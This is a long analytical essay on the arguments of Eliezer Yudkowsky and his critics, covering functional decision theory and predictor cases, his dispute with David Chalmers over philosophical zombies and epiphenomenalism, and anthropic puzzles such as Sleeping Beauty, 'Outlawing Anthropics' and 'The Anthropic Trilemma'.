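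MacAskill anticipated this sort of reply. On most accounts of which computation a physical process runs, if part of the US economy happened to mirror your decision procedure, then supposing that the procedure gave a different output would also mean supposing that the economy was different. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must not have this result. He adds that he also needs facts about which computation is running for other purposes, such as saying whether an organism is suffering. That doesn't supply an account, though it gives people who think the mind is a kind of computation a reason to expect one.

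A reader of Adelstein's essay suggested a test that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the symbols. For your purposes, two things run the same algorithm if knowing the output of one helps you work out the output of the other. Suppose you are a program in a red room, playing a prisoner's dilemma against a twin in a blue room. Your twin's programming language differs from yours only in swapping capital and small letters. You assume that you cooperate, prove that neither the colour nor the spelling affects the result, and conclude that your twin cooperates too.

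The test answers MacAskill's calculators well, since the change of notation makes no difference in the proof. But the program still draws conclusions from an assumption about its own output that may be false, so the test works only as long as the program doesn't prove too early what it will do. A program that has already proved it will take $5 rather than $10 can also prove that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing.

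### Predictors who never look at your reasoning

MacAskill gives two cases in which the predictor does not run your algorithm or anything like it. In one, Scots tend to take one box and the English two, and the predictor goes by nationality alone. In the other, she has painted a box your favourite colour, knowing that you will struggle not to pick it. In both cases, FDT treats the link between choice and prediction as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, and that the original appeal of one-boxing had nothing to do with the predictor's method.

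Armstrong and several others replied that two-boxing is correct when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality, since an English player can't become Scottish by taking only one box. One reader noted that even EDT might recommend two-boxing, because a player who knows that she is English and that the English never get the million learns nothing more about the box's contents from her choice.

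Adelstein uses a better example, in which the predictor checks for a gene that is correlated with two-boxing. If players don't know whether they have the gene, one-boxing is good evidence that they'll get a million dollars, so EDT recommends one-boxing and FDT recommends two-boxing. Yudkowsky can accept this, because the case has the same structure as the smoking lesion. But then he can't defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem just on the grounds that one-boxers end up richer, because they end up richer in the gene case too.

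Demski is more sympathetic to MacAskill's complaint and thinks FDT two-boxes more often than its supporters would like. In one known problem, a powerful agent faces a simple predictor that reasons about the agent without simulating it. The agent works out exactly what the predictor did, treats that as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the opaque box empty.

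An obvious way to make FDT definite is to ask how much you would expect to get on learning that your procedure returns each answer. This doesn't require supposing anything impossible, and any correlation counts. Adelstein shows that it turns FDT into a form of EDT that, like UDT, evaluates choices as if before any observation. In the gene case, learning that your procedure one-boxes suggests that you lack the unlucky gene, so you should one-box. In the lesion case, learning that it refrains from smoking suggests that you are healthy, so you should refrain, which is the answer Yudkowsky built his theory to avoid.

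One could amend FDT to count only correlations with other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. But Adelstein imagines an algorithm that checks whether you have the lesion and, if you do, damages your health and makes you more likely to smoke. Its output correlates with yours, so under the amended theory you still shouldn't smoke. He is right that correlation alone is inadequate. FDT needs a relation narrower than correlation but broader than causation.

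Some researchers are willing to move towards EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some supporters of FDT hope for a version that conditions on logical facts, though nobody has defined the probabilities it would need. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a form of EDT for agents that predict a world containing themselves. It is meant to capture FDT's sensitivity to similar agents by ordinary conditioning. This makes the method more definite, but it also has EDT's problem with the lesion, unless the tickle defence works.

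### Logical counterfactuals and game trees

A logical counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if some logical or mathematical fact were different. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic such a supposition violates and how the violation affects other statements, but said it wasn't clear that these questions were meaningful. Two years later, Soares and Yudkowsky called the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical".

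Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't found a method in the meantime. They discuss an operation that would make a chosen logical sentence true and adjust everything else to fit, but admit that they don't know how to define it, which is why their formula needs a ready-made graph. Disclosing the gap counts in their favour, but anyone who deferred to them on how serious it was would have been more optimistic than Soares had recently been.

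Demski points to modal UDT, which he describes as a toy model. It uses the logic of provability to define the possibilities a program compares, based on what the program can and can't prove. These possibilities are well-defined even though the program will do only one thing. Demski says the model makes him think there is something to find.

He also thinks we don't need logical counterfactuals for much of the dispute, because UDT already gives clear answers in single-player games. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, we can represent the predictor's simulation as another point in the game where the same player moves with the same information. A policy assigns one move to each state of information, so the player and the simulation act alike by definition. We can then compare policies before the game begins without supposing any false arithmetic.

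This works well when the predictor runs an exact simulation. For other predictors, whoever draws the game has to decide whether the predictor's model counts as the same player, which is the question MacAskill raised. Demski acknowledges that the approach doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic. He says FDT was partly vague by design, as an umbrella term for a family of theories.

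### Armstrong's pragmatic version

Armstrong's version of FDT, from July 2026, leaves "the same algorithm" undefined and has the agent take four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she can expect from it.
2. She looks for processes elsewhere that probably match her own way of deciding, once she relabels their inputs and outputs.
3. For each match, she finds the plan that would do best if the other process followed it too. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and otherwise assumes that the world ignores her plan.
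4. She adopts the best such plan if it beats CDT's recommendation. If none does, she follows CDT.

The two calculators match, because adding or removing a minus sign turns one's output into the other's. A match can be partial, so someone playing against a copy of herself needs to know only that they will either both cooperate or both defect. The US economy is excluded because nobody has found a match with it that an agent could use. Armstrong would check matches by ordinary means, such as comparing code, looking for inputs on which two processes differ, and running randomised trials on anyone who claims to be a predictor.

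A randomised trial could distinguish a simulator from someone who tests for a gene. If we offered randomly chosen players a large bonus for taking both boxes, and the simulator included the offer in her simulations, her forecasts would change with their choices. The gene test's results would not change. A similar trial would show that Adelstein's lesion checker doesn't respond to people's decisions. So where people can run the experiment, Armstrong can at least partly answer the demand for something narrower than correlation.

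Armstrong's weighting also helps with another of MacAskill's complaints. MacAskill imagined making a lesion-like process gradually more like a predictor, and objected that at some point a tiny change would switch FDT from two-boxing to one-boxing. Defenders replied that all decisions have such thresholds, as when one hotel's price rises above another's. But the hotels are about equally good at the threshold, and the original theory doesn't guarantee the same for one-boxing and two-boxing. Armstrong's third step does, because if *q* is the probability that a perfect match is real, one-boxing is better by *q* × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so the options are equal when *q* is one in a thousand.

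Such a low threshold is hard to reconcile with what Armstrong says about human predictors. He thinks his agent would usually two-box against a perceptive person, though he grants a real connection between the agent's thinking and that person's guess. Perhaps he considers the match too unlikely to pass the second step, but then the theory needs a cut-off, and he doesn't give one.

The pragmatic version also gives up the idea that a situation has one rational answer. Armstrong says that agents who differ in their ability to find matches will legitimately decide differently. An agent who misses a match falls back on CDT. The pragmatic version doesn't completely avoid impossible suppositions either, since the agent still considers plans that she won't follow. Armstrong relies on a fixed format to stop her reasoning before it reaches a contradiction. He admits that this fails against a predictor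 who rewards her for choosing her second-best option.

### Do CDT and EDT have the same problem?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that rival theories face the same problem. In a deterministic world a follower of CDT can do only one thing, so she too compares acts that can't all happen. Anyone who says FDT's followers can't control what their function returns should also say that CDT's followers can't control what their bodies do.

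But the suppositions are different. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, handled determinism by supposing a small local violation of the laws of nature just before the act. This breaks the actual laws but isn't a contradiction, because the laws, unlike the sum of 6288 and 1048, could have been different. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also needs only possible worlds. He proposes judging an option by those where you take it and every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is.

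CDT still relies on unfinished work. One defender of FDT asked what makes one of Lewis's worlds closer to ours than another, and a second said that Pearl's definition of causation is ultimately circular. J. Dmitri Gallow, who defends CDT in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), says that some cases involving knowledge of the future are problems for our theories of supposition, not for CDT itself.

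Demski once made the stronger claim that physics is mathematics, so supposing any different physical event also means supposing different mathematics. A commenter answered that one can describe the world with equations, change its state at one moment, and calculate what happens next. The change breaks the laws of physics at that moment, but the calculation is well defined. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

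EDT is closer to FDT's position, since it has trouble with options the agent is certain she won't take. People are rarely that certain about themselves, but a program that can read its own code might be. Soares and Fallenstein saw the same difficulty in a version of UDT that conditions on its own output.

Yudkowsky argued in defence in 2010 that CDT also takes its causal graph as given. Demski adds that a robot playing repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers. That may be so, but FDT was already clearest about exact copies. For other cases, it still lacks anything like Pearl's methods for finding causes.

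Adelstein still goes too far when he says that FDT gives almost no judgement in almost any case, since it agrees with CDT in most everyday choices. It is least definite about people who predict each other imperfectly, from partial knowledge and rough resemblance. Yudkowsky and Soares say the theory matters in practice partly because such predictions lie behind contracts, alliances and threats.

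## The zombie argument and the exchange with David Chalmers

In decision theory, philosophers criticize a theory Yudkowsky proposed, but in the philosophy of mind he is the critic, and his main target is the zombie argument. A philosophical zombie is an imagined physical duplicate of a conscious being that has no conscious experience. If your zombie twin stubbed its toe, it would shout and complain but feel nothing. Hardly anyone thinks zombies exist, but the argument is about whether they could have existed. David Chalmers, who co-ran the PhilPapers Survey, has made the best-known case that they could.

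### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers wants to refute materialism, also called physicalism, which is the view that everything is physical, including consciousness. The spring 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains what is at stake with an image adapted from the philosopher Saul Kripke. In it, God creates a universe by settling every physical fact, down to the position of each particle and the laws it obeys. Materialists have to say that God needs to do nothing more to make people conscious.

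In *Imagination, Indexicality, and Intensions*, Chalmers (2004) argues the opposite. Let P be the complete microphysical truth about the world, and let Q be a truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain.

1. P without Q is conceivable.
2. If something is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If P without Q is possible, materialism is false.
4. So materialism is false.

When Chalmers says that zombies are conceivable, he means *ideally* conceivable, so that no amount of reasoning would turn up a contradiction in the idea. Being easy to picture isn't enough, since people could easily picture a circle whose circumference and diameter were in a ratio of whole numbers until mathematicians proved that there can't be one. Chalmers thinks zombies pass this test because physics describes structure and function, and no such description seems to imply anything about how an experience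 feels.

Some materialists reject the first step. Daniel Dennett compared imagining a zombie to imagining someone whose body works perfectly but who lacks health. Others accept the first step but reject the second. They point out that water is H2O in every possible world, although nobody could have discovered this just by thinking, and say pain might be a brain process in the same way. Kripke replied that when we seem to imagine water that isn't H2O, we are really imagining some other watery stuff. He argued that this explanation doesn't work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain.

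### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky begins his essay *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) by pointing out that failing to notice a contradiction doesn't mean there isn't one. He says it can be extremely hard to find out whether even simple logical formulas are consistent. He is right, but Chalmers's notion of "ideal" conceivability already allows for this.

His main argument concerns what people say about consciousness. Chalmers and his allies agree that zombie philosophers would write the same papers as ours. When a philosopher types "I am conscious", we can trace the causes back from the fingers through the nerves to the brain, and the philosopher's zombie twin has the same physical causes at every stage. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who accepts zombies must accept epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has physical causes but no physical effects.

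Yudkowsky thinks epiphenomenalism is absurd. When you attend to your own awareness and then say aloud, "I am aware that I am aware," your awareness seems to have something to do with your lips moving. An epiphenomenalist has to say that a separate physical process moved them, and that what you said happened to be true. Yudkowsky compares this to believing that fires release a substance called phlogiston, which affects nothing, and that fires melt snow for some other reason.

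The same problem arises if we treat people's claims to be conscious as evidence. If you would say "I am conscious" whether or not you were, your saying so gives nobody any reason to believe it.

Chalmers had already described the difficulty in his 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*, where he imagined his zombie twin at a computer, writing about consciousness. The twin has no consciousness, so its claims must have some other explanation, and that explanation also works for Chalmers's own claims. He called this the paradox of phenomenal judgment and discussed it again in his reply to critics, *Materialism and the Metaphysics of Modality*. Yudkowsky quotes the passage from the book at length and says that a lesser philosopher would have missed the implication or refused to face it. He presents his own contribution as refuting Chalmers's last defence.

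Chalmers argues that having an experience justifies believing in it, even if the experience doesn't cause the belief. He experiences red and his zombie twin doesn't, so only Chalmers is justified in believing he does. Yudkowsky replies that Chalmers typed this defence with physical fingers, and so did the twin. He argues that if some part of Chalmers has direct access to his experiences, that part had no influence on Chalmers's book. The part that wrote the book would have written the same words in a world without consciousness, so it was right by luck.

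Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to epiphenomenalism, denied in the comments that luck was involved. He said that a law of nature links brain states to experiences and is as dependable as any other law. He also thought that a zombie's words mean nothing, so a zombie can't draw a bad conclusion. Another commenter answered that the law itself needs explaining. Countless other laws would have paired the same brains with different experiences, and it would be a strange coincidence if ours just happened to make people's remarks about their experiences true.

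Yudkowsky has the stronger argument in this exchange. Chappell's law would make talk match experience reliably, but it doesn't explain why they match. Yudkowsky's argument isn't new, though. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, G. F. Stout complained in 1931 that if epiphenomenalism were true, human bodies would have gone on writing books and arguing about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything.

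### Chalmers's reply and the entailment claim

Chalmers replied in the comments under *Zombies! Zombies?*. He said that Yudkowsky's arguments were directed at epiphenomenalism, which he called "a much easier target" than the possibility of zombies. He wrote that he endorsed the claim that zombies are possible but did not endorse epiphenomenalism. He thinks the zombie argument shows that one of three views is true, and epiphenomenalism is one of the three.

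The second is interactionism, Descartes's view that consciousness is non-physical but affects the body. The third is Russellian monism, named after Bertrand Russell. Physics describes how particles behave but leaves open what they are like in themselves. Russellian monists suggest that the inner nature of particles is consciousness, or something simpler from which consciousness is built. Consciousness then has effects because it is part of what produces the behavior that physics describes.

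Chalmers explains how supporters of both views can accept zombies, even though removing a cause seems like it should change what happens. An interactionist can imagine a world where every particle moves as it does here, but something else causes the movements that minds cause in our world. Those movements might even have no cause, which would leave some physical events without an explanation, but Chalmers doesn't think that's impossible. A Russellian monist can imagine particles that behave like ours but have a different inner nature, or none.

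Yudkowsky replied that zombies are possible if and only if consciousness has no effects that an outside observer could detect. He said that if an interactionist's zombie world contains only the physical causes, its description is incomplete, and the zombies would be writing papers about consciousness "for literally no reason". He was less sure about Russellian monism, which he admitted still confused him. He reasoned that if you can strip out an electron's inner nature and still have a real electron, then that nature was doing nothing, and if you can't, the zombie world isn't real.

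### Casper and two meanings of "physically identical"

In *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*, Adelstein tests the entailment by imagining a spirit called Casper. Casper has experiences but no body, and no instrument can detect him. Once every thousand years he wishes that a certain planet would disappear, and it does. A second imagined world has no Casper, but the same planets disappear at the same moments because of an extra law of nature. The same physical events happen in both worlds, yet in the first Casper destroys planets. So the fact that a physically identical world could lack Casper doesn't show that he has no effects.

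Some readers objected that the extra law changes the physics, so the two worlds aren't physically identical. The two sides rely on different meanings of "physically identical." Chalmers needs only that the worlds have the same physical events, with every particle in the same place at every moment. Yudkowsky's entailment also needs those events to have the same causes.

| View | What consciousness does | Could a world with the same physical events lack consciousness? | Could it also have all the same causes? |
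|---|---|---|---|
| Epiphenomenalism | Nothing physical | Yes | Yes |
| Interactionism | Moves matter | Yes, if something else or nothing does the moving | No |
| Russellian monism | Forms the inner nature of what physics describes | Yes, if matter has another inner nature or none | No |
| Materialism | Whatever the physical process it consists of does | No | No |

Only epiphenomenalists can accept the zombies in the last column, so Yudkowsky is right about those, but almost by definition. If a world can contain every cause of our physical events and no consciousness, then consciousness isn't one of those causes. Interactionists and Russellian monists can agree, and add that they mean the zombies in the previous column. Those are enough to refute materialism, because a materialist can't accept either kind.

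Yudkowsky's dilemma about the electron leaves out the option of replacing the electron's inner nature with a different one. A steel beam could replace a wooden beam that holds up a roof, but that doesn't mean the wooden beam is doing nothing.

But his definition wasn't eccentric. *Are Zombies Logically Possible?* defines a zombie as living in a world with the same physical laws as ours. When Yudkowsky answered Adelstein in 2023, he quoted a passage from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that also appears in the 2008 version. It requires zombies to be subject to the "causal closure of the physical" (roughly, that every physical effect has a physical cause). But even if the zombie world is closed in this way, ours may not be. According to the same entry, accepting zombies doesn't commit anyone to epiphenomenalism, and an interactionist will define zombies as having physical causes wherever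 we have mental ones.

### What survives of the equivalence

Yudkowsky could have reached most of his conclusion by adding the premise that, in our world, physics fully explains how brains behave, with no help from a separate mind. If that is true, interactionism is false, and anyone who accepts zombies must choose between epiphenomenalism and Russellian monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats neither alternative to epiphenomenalism as easy, because interactionism conflicts with the evidence that physical events have physical causes and the Russellian idea is obscure. But this argument doesn't rule out Russellian monism, and Chalmers had already said that he was "fairly sympathetic" to it.

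A weaker conclusion also follows without any premise about our world. If a zombie world with complete physical causes is possible, then a world just like it but with added experiences that do nothing seems possible too. So people who accept that zombies are possible seem committed to the view that epiphenomenalism *could* have been true, even if they think it is false here. If epiphenomenalism turned out to be self-contradictory, zombies would be impossible on every view.

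The philosopher Robert Kirk makes a similar argument. Suppose your brain processes produced tiny electric currents that matched their pattern exactly but had no effect on your brain. You couldn't attend to the currents, remember them or compare them, and you wouldn't know they were there. Kirk thinks the same would be true of experiences that had no effects. But being conscious involves being able to notice and think about one's experiences, so he concludes that the idea of such experiences contradicts itself. Chalmers answers that we are directly acquainted with our experiences, and that this acquaintance doesn't require them to cause anything.

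Yudkowsky needed an argument like Kirk's. He promises to look for a contradiction but mostly argues that epiphenomenalism requires too many unexplained coincidences and that rival theories are simpler. Those are good reasons to think epiphenomenalism is false, but as one of his commenters pointed out, they don't show that it is impossible. Without the two-way entailment, they don't count against zombies.

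### How serious was the mistake?

Adelstein calls it "a really basic error", one that "no publishing academic philosopher could make". But the academic philosopher John Perry had already made the same claim in a 2001 book from MIT Press, arguing that zombies are possible if and only if epiphenomenalism is true. Chalmers answered him in a philosophy journal four years before Yudkowsky's essay, and then reported that Perry seemed to have conceded that the zombie argument doesn't assume epiphenomenalism.

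A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed with Adelstein about why Yudkowsky was wrong, but called the error "quite subtle" and said that students often make far worse ones. The commenter also pointed out that many philosophers of mind think zombies do lead to epiphenomenalism, given some plausible further assumptions. Adelstein admitted that he had exaggerated a bit in saying that no undergraduate would make Yudkowsky's error.

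Competent people have defended the entailment, but Yudkowsky's account of what philosophers believe is inaccurate. He wrote that if zombies are possible then consciousness is "extra-physical", and that "the standard term for this position" is epiphenomenalism. The usual terms are dualism and non-physicalism. He also told readers that Chalmers thought consciousness has no effects, assured them that he wasn't attacking a straw man, and sent them to an encyclopedia entry that contradicts him on the entailment.

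Yudkowsky had some excuse for misreading Chalmers. In the passages Yudkowsky quotes, Chalmers writes as though physics explains everything people say, and another commenter who knew the book recalled that Chalmers would choose epiphenomenalism over denying that consciousness exists. But Chappell told Yudkowsky in the comments that Chalmers wasn't committed to the view, and pointed him to the reply to Perry. Chalmers then told him the same thing. Eight years later, Yudkowsky's shortened version of the essay, *Zombies Redacted*, still said that Chalmers "specifies" that consciousness is epiphenomenal. In 2023 Yudkowsky said he had never meant that philosophers openly draw this conclusion, only that they are confused about what the thought experiment shows. That is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about the standard term.

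The original mistake is weak evidence about Yudkowsky's ability, since Perry made a similar one. Leaving it in the essay after Chalmers had corrected it is worse, especially because newcomers may know Chalmers's views only from this essay.

### Zombies as a test of other people's judgement

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 24% of respondents said that zombies are possible, 37% that they are conceivable but not possible, and 16% that they are inconceivable. The rest gave other answers. Just over half therefore agree with Yudkowsky that zombies are impossible, so he isn't opposing most philosophers on this question. Fewer share his suspicion that the idea hides a contradiction, which is closest to the view of the 16%. In 2008 he guessed that a substantial fraction of philosophers of consciousness, "possibly a majority", accepted the possibility of zombies. The survey figures cover philosophers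 in general, so they don't settle whether he was right about the specialists.

He has been far more certain than one would expect from these numbers. In his December 2009 post *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, he asked how to tell which people who reject conventional opinion are worth listening to. He proposed starting from a few "slam-dunks" and seeing who gets them right. He could think of three: atheism, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and the rejection of zombies. If people who got all three right were unusually likely to believe in, say, cold fusion, he would look at it more closely. He acknowledged that the three examples are more like each other than like a question about diet. One reader warned that publishing the list would encourage people to adopt the approved answers to look rational.

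Yudkowsky has also used the zombie debate to dismiss disagreement. Adelstein quotes him as saying that if philosophers still consider the debate open, they are "too slow" to be much use to him. In another quotation, he defends giving no weight to the opinions of people who endorse zombies, even on questions where he is unsure of many details.

A test like this works only if competent people hardly ever fail it, and Yudkowsky's own judgements suggest that some competent people do. In the comments on his essay he called Chalmers far more adept at philosophy than the neuroscientist Christof Koch, and he has named Derek Parfit as one of the few philosophers whose work he finds useful. Adelstein says that Parfit believed in zombies too. The test also penalises people for a view they may not hold, since an interactionist who accepts zombies agrees with Yudkowsky that consciousness affects what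 we say. Finally, it gives people who rely on it a reason to ignore Chalmers and Chappell, who told Yudkowsky that he had misdescribed the position.

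## Anthropic reasoning and Pascal's mugging

Between 2007 and 2013, Yudkowsky published several puzzles about copied observers and about tiny chances of enormous payoffs. He admitted that he couldn't fully solve them and asked readers for help. By contrast, he counts the rejection of zombies among his "slam-dunks".

Anthropic reasoning concerns what one can infer from the fact that one exists as a particular observer. *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle* introduces the subject with a fishing example. If you catch a hundred fish and all of them are longer than six inches, you can't conclude that the pond has no smaller ones unless you know that your net can hold them. Observers face a similar problem because nobody can observe a universe without observers.

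The standard puzzle is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? "Halfers" say one half, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake up. "Thirders" say one third, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads. The philosopher Adam Elga defended one third in 2000, and David Lewis replied in defense of one half in 2001, before Yudkowsky took up a related case.

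### "Outlawing Anthropics"

In *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), Yudkowsky asks you to imagine going to sleep and waking as twenty copies, each in a separate room. If a coin lands heads, 18 copies wake in green rooms and 2 in red ones. If it lands tails, the numbers are reversed. You wake in a green room. A copy is nine times as likely to see green after heads as after tails, so you become 90% confident of heads. Many halfers can agree, since there are twenty copies either way.

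An experimenter now offers everyone in a green room the same deal. If they all say yes, he will give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. You care equally about all the copies.

| | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if they say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 × $1 = $18 | 2 × −$3 = −$6 | $12 |
| Tails | 2 × $1 = $2 | 18 × −$3 = −$54 | −$52 |

- Before you go to sleep: 0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × (−$52) = −$20
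- After you see green: 0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = $5.60

So you go to sleep hoping that your copies will say no, and you wake up wanting to say yes. People often change their plans when they learn something unexpected, but you knew all along that some of your copies would see green, whichever way the coin fell.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that he had double-counted the gains of the people in green rooms, so he tried a version that left out gains to people. A machine whose only goal is to maximize the number of paperclips can accept a deal that creates one paperclip if the coin landed heads and destroys three if it landed tails. Beforehand, the deal's expected value is −1 paperclip, but for a copy of the machine that has seen a green room, it is +0.6.

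Yudkowsky concluded that an agent able to rewrite itself would stop updating on anthropic evidence, and he suggested, half seriously, that everyone could throw out anthropic reasoning. But then he couldn't see how to avoid concluding that he was a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms by chance out of scattered matter, with false memories of a life. Such minds might vastly outnumber ordinary people in a large enough universe, and someone who won't treat her own orderly experience as evidence has trouble ruling out that she is one. Yudkowsky found the argument from inconsistency "pretty damned compelling" and its consequence "more than ordinarily unpalatable", and he left the conflict unresolved.

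A reader who posts as Psy-Kosh then showed that the puzzle arises even without copies. Twenty ordinary people meet and agree on a strategy. Each then draws a marble from a bucket that holds either 18 green and 2 red marbles or the reverse, and everyone with a green marble gets the experimenter's offer. The sums are the same as before. Yet nobody doubts that a person who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green. So if the puzzle were a reason to give up anthropic updating, it would also be a reason to give up updating on ordinary evidence, such as the color of a marble.

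Yudkowsky called this "an extremely good point" and added a note about it to his post. He told readers that his puzzle still stood but that his diagnosis of it was wrong. He handled this correction much better than the one from Chalmers, whose view he was still misdescribing eight years later.

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had described a similar conflict in 1997. An absent-minded driver comes to two identical exits and can't remember whether he has already passed one. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both. If he has to choose one rule for both exits, he should drive on, because a driver who always leaves will leave at the first and get 0. But when he reaches an exit intending to drive on, there seems to be an even chance that it's the second, so leaving looks worth 2, more than the 1 he gets for driving on.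 Yudkowsky's case has the same conflict between the best plan and the act that looks best partway through it.

### What went wrong with the $5.60

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote his doctoral thesis on anthropic reasoning, suggested to Yudkowsky that the copies should divide the responsibility. Yudkowsky admitted that his first reaction was "Ewwww". Under this proposal, if the coin landed heads, you are one of 18 people whose agreement produces the $12, so you should count an eighteenth of it. If it landed tails, you should count half of the $52 loss. Agreeing is then worth 0.9 × $12 ÷ 18 − 0.1 × $52 ÷ 2 = −$2, so you refuse.

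Ugly or not, the rule identifies the problem, which is that the $5.60 comes from counting the good outcome nine times as often as the bad one, although the group makes only one decision either way. After heads, 18 people each include the full $12 gain in their calculations, while after tails only two people each include the full $52 loss.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches the same answer by evaluating the policy "say yes on seeing green" before anyone sees a room's color, when its expected value is −$20. Stuart Armstrong developed this approach into anthropic decision theory in a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In his theory, copies who know that they reason alike treat their choices as linked, and each picks the linked choice that best serves her values without estimating how likely she is to be in one position or another. Armstrong calls the links self-confirming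 because they hold if the copies believe in them. In Yudkowsky's case, everyone in a green room says no.

In Sleeping Beauty, the theory's advice depends on what she cares about. Suppose that each time she wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. She can buy one ticket after heads and two after tails. If she wants the largest total, she should pay up to 67 cents a ticket, as a thirder would. If she wants the best average result per awakening, she should pay no more than 50 cents, as a halfer would. On this account, halfers and thirders bet differently because they value outcomes differently, and Beauty can decide what to do without settling who is right about the coin.

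Some people think this only moves the problem. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, observed that it turns anthropic questions into ethical ones. Suppose two theories of physics fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many people. The thirder's method, extended to this case, makes the theory with more people a trillion times more likely, so physicists wouldn't need to run even a cheap experiment to check. Most people find that absurd. Under UDT, the question becomes whether saving a dollar for each of a trillion people in the more populous universe is worth one death in the other. That may be a better question, but it isn't about what physicists should believe. One LessWrong contributor complained that UDT hides the original problem instead of solving it. If you went through many copying experiments, you would see green rooms with some frequency, and a theory about your values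 doesn't predict that frequency.

The puzzle also probably gives no reason to abandon the 90%. A commenter on *Outlawing anthropics dissolving the dilemma*, which argues for staying at 50%, changed the bet so that each person in a green room decides only for themselves, winning $1 if the coin landed heads and losing $3 if it landed tails. At 50% the bet is worth −$1, so they refuse it. But beforehand you would want everyone who sees green to accept, since together they can expect 0.5 × $18 − 0.5 × $6 = $6. At 90% the bet is worth 60 cents, so they accept. The 90% therefore works when people bet separately, and it leads them to the wrong choice in Yudkowsky's version only because they share one bet.

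*The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* also keeps the 90%. It treats the plan made beforehand as an agreement among all the participants, not as any one person's decision, and mentions recent discussion of the case by the statistician Radford Neal. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) raises a more general objection. Its author sees no reason why our beliefs about our own position should depend on which beliefs work well with evidential decision theory, and is puzzled by how confident people are on these subjects, "my past self included".

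Anthropic reasoning also has critics in philosophy, but their reasons differ from Yudkowsky's. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropics* argues that the method is incoherent and doesn't match how statisticians handle selection effects like the fishing net. Someone who accepts that argument has grounds for outlawing anthropics that don't depend on bets.

### The Anthropic Trilemma

Later in 2009, in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky described a problem that he said had been "gnawing at me for years". Suppose you are a computer program that someone can pause, copy and restart. If one of your two copies will see red and the other green, it seems you should expect each colour with 50% probability. Suppose also that three copies have three times as much experience as one, and that identical copies can merge back into a single program.

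You can now win the lottery. Buy a ticket with a one in a billion chance and pause yourself before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds so that they can all enjoy the news, and then merges them. If you lose, it simply wakes you. Winning has a billionth of the probability but a trillion times the experience, so it outweighs losing by about a thousand to one. You should be 99.9% confident that the next thing you see will be a winning ticket. (Yudkowsky specifies a quantum lottery, so that on the many-worlds view some version of you really does win.)

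Yudkowsky lists five responses and finds something wrong with each, but he calls the problem a trilemma because he doubts that the last two solve it.

| Response | What it commits you to |
|---|---|
| The trick works | You can steer your own future experience with a burst of computing power, and nobody else will ever notice |
| Expect to win, then to have lost | Five seconds after waking you should expect to have won, and after fifteen to have lost |
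| You have no personal future | The person who wakes up tomorrow with your memories is no more "you" than Britney Spears is |
| Extra copies add no experience | A trillion identical copies count the same as one |
| Copying works like quantum branching | Splitting divides a fixed amount of experience, and merging adds the parts back together |

The second response, which Bostrom proposed, breaks an ordinary rule of probability. Anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so the chance of winning can't drop between those times. The fourth response brings back the Boltzmann brains, since in a huge universe the true version of your experience would no longer outweigh one that arose by chance by occurring more often. A programmer could also get around the fourth response by showing each copy a slightly different detail and making them all forget it before they merge.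 The fifth would work if minds obeyed the same rule as quantum states, but Yudkowsky couldn't see what would enforce that rule when people can add or remove processors at will.

Yudkowsky was most reluctant to give up the idea of a personal future. He doubted that, if he were truly selfish, he could jump off a cliff believing that somebody else would hit the ground. Many readers told him to give the idea up anyway, or said that a person's future self is whoever she chooses to care about. In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he imagined resolving to count only lottery winners as himself, then waking up to find that he had lost. He said he "still sorta" thought there was more to explain. One reader noted that Yudkowsky had thought hard about the problem and found it difficult, while most replies, including the reader's own, called the solution obvious.

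*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, a 2011 reply, tries to make the question more definite by asking whether you would give up a chocolate bar now so that, if you win, one of your copies gets two. The author wouldn't, because any particular copy is such a small part of what might happen. This approach gives a clear answer once you have decided how much you care about each copy, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question, which was what he would see next. In later debates about quantum measurement, physicists have used a similar story in which two copies of one observer wake in differently coloured rooms and then merge.

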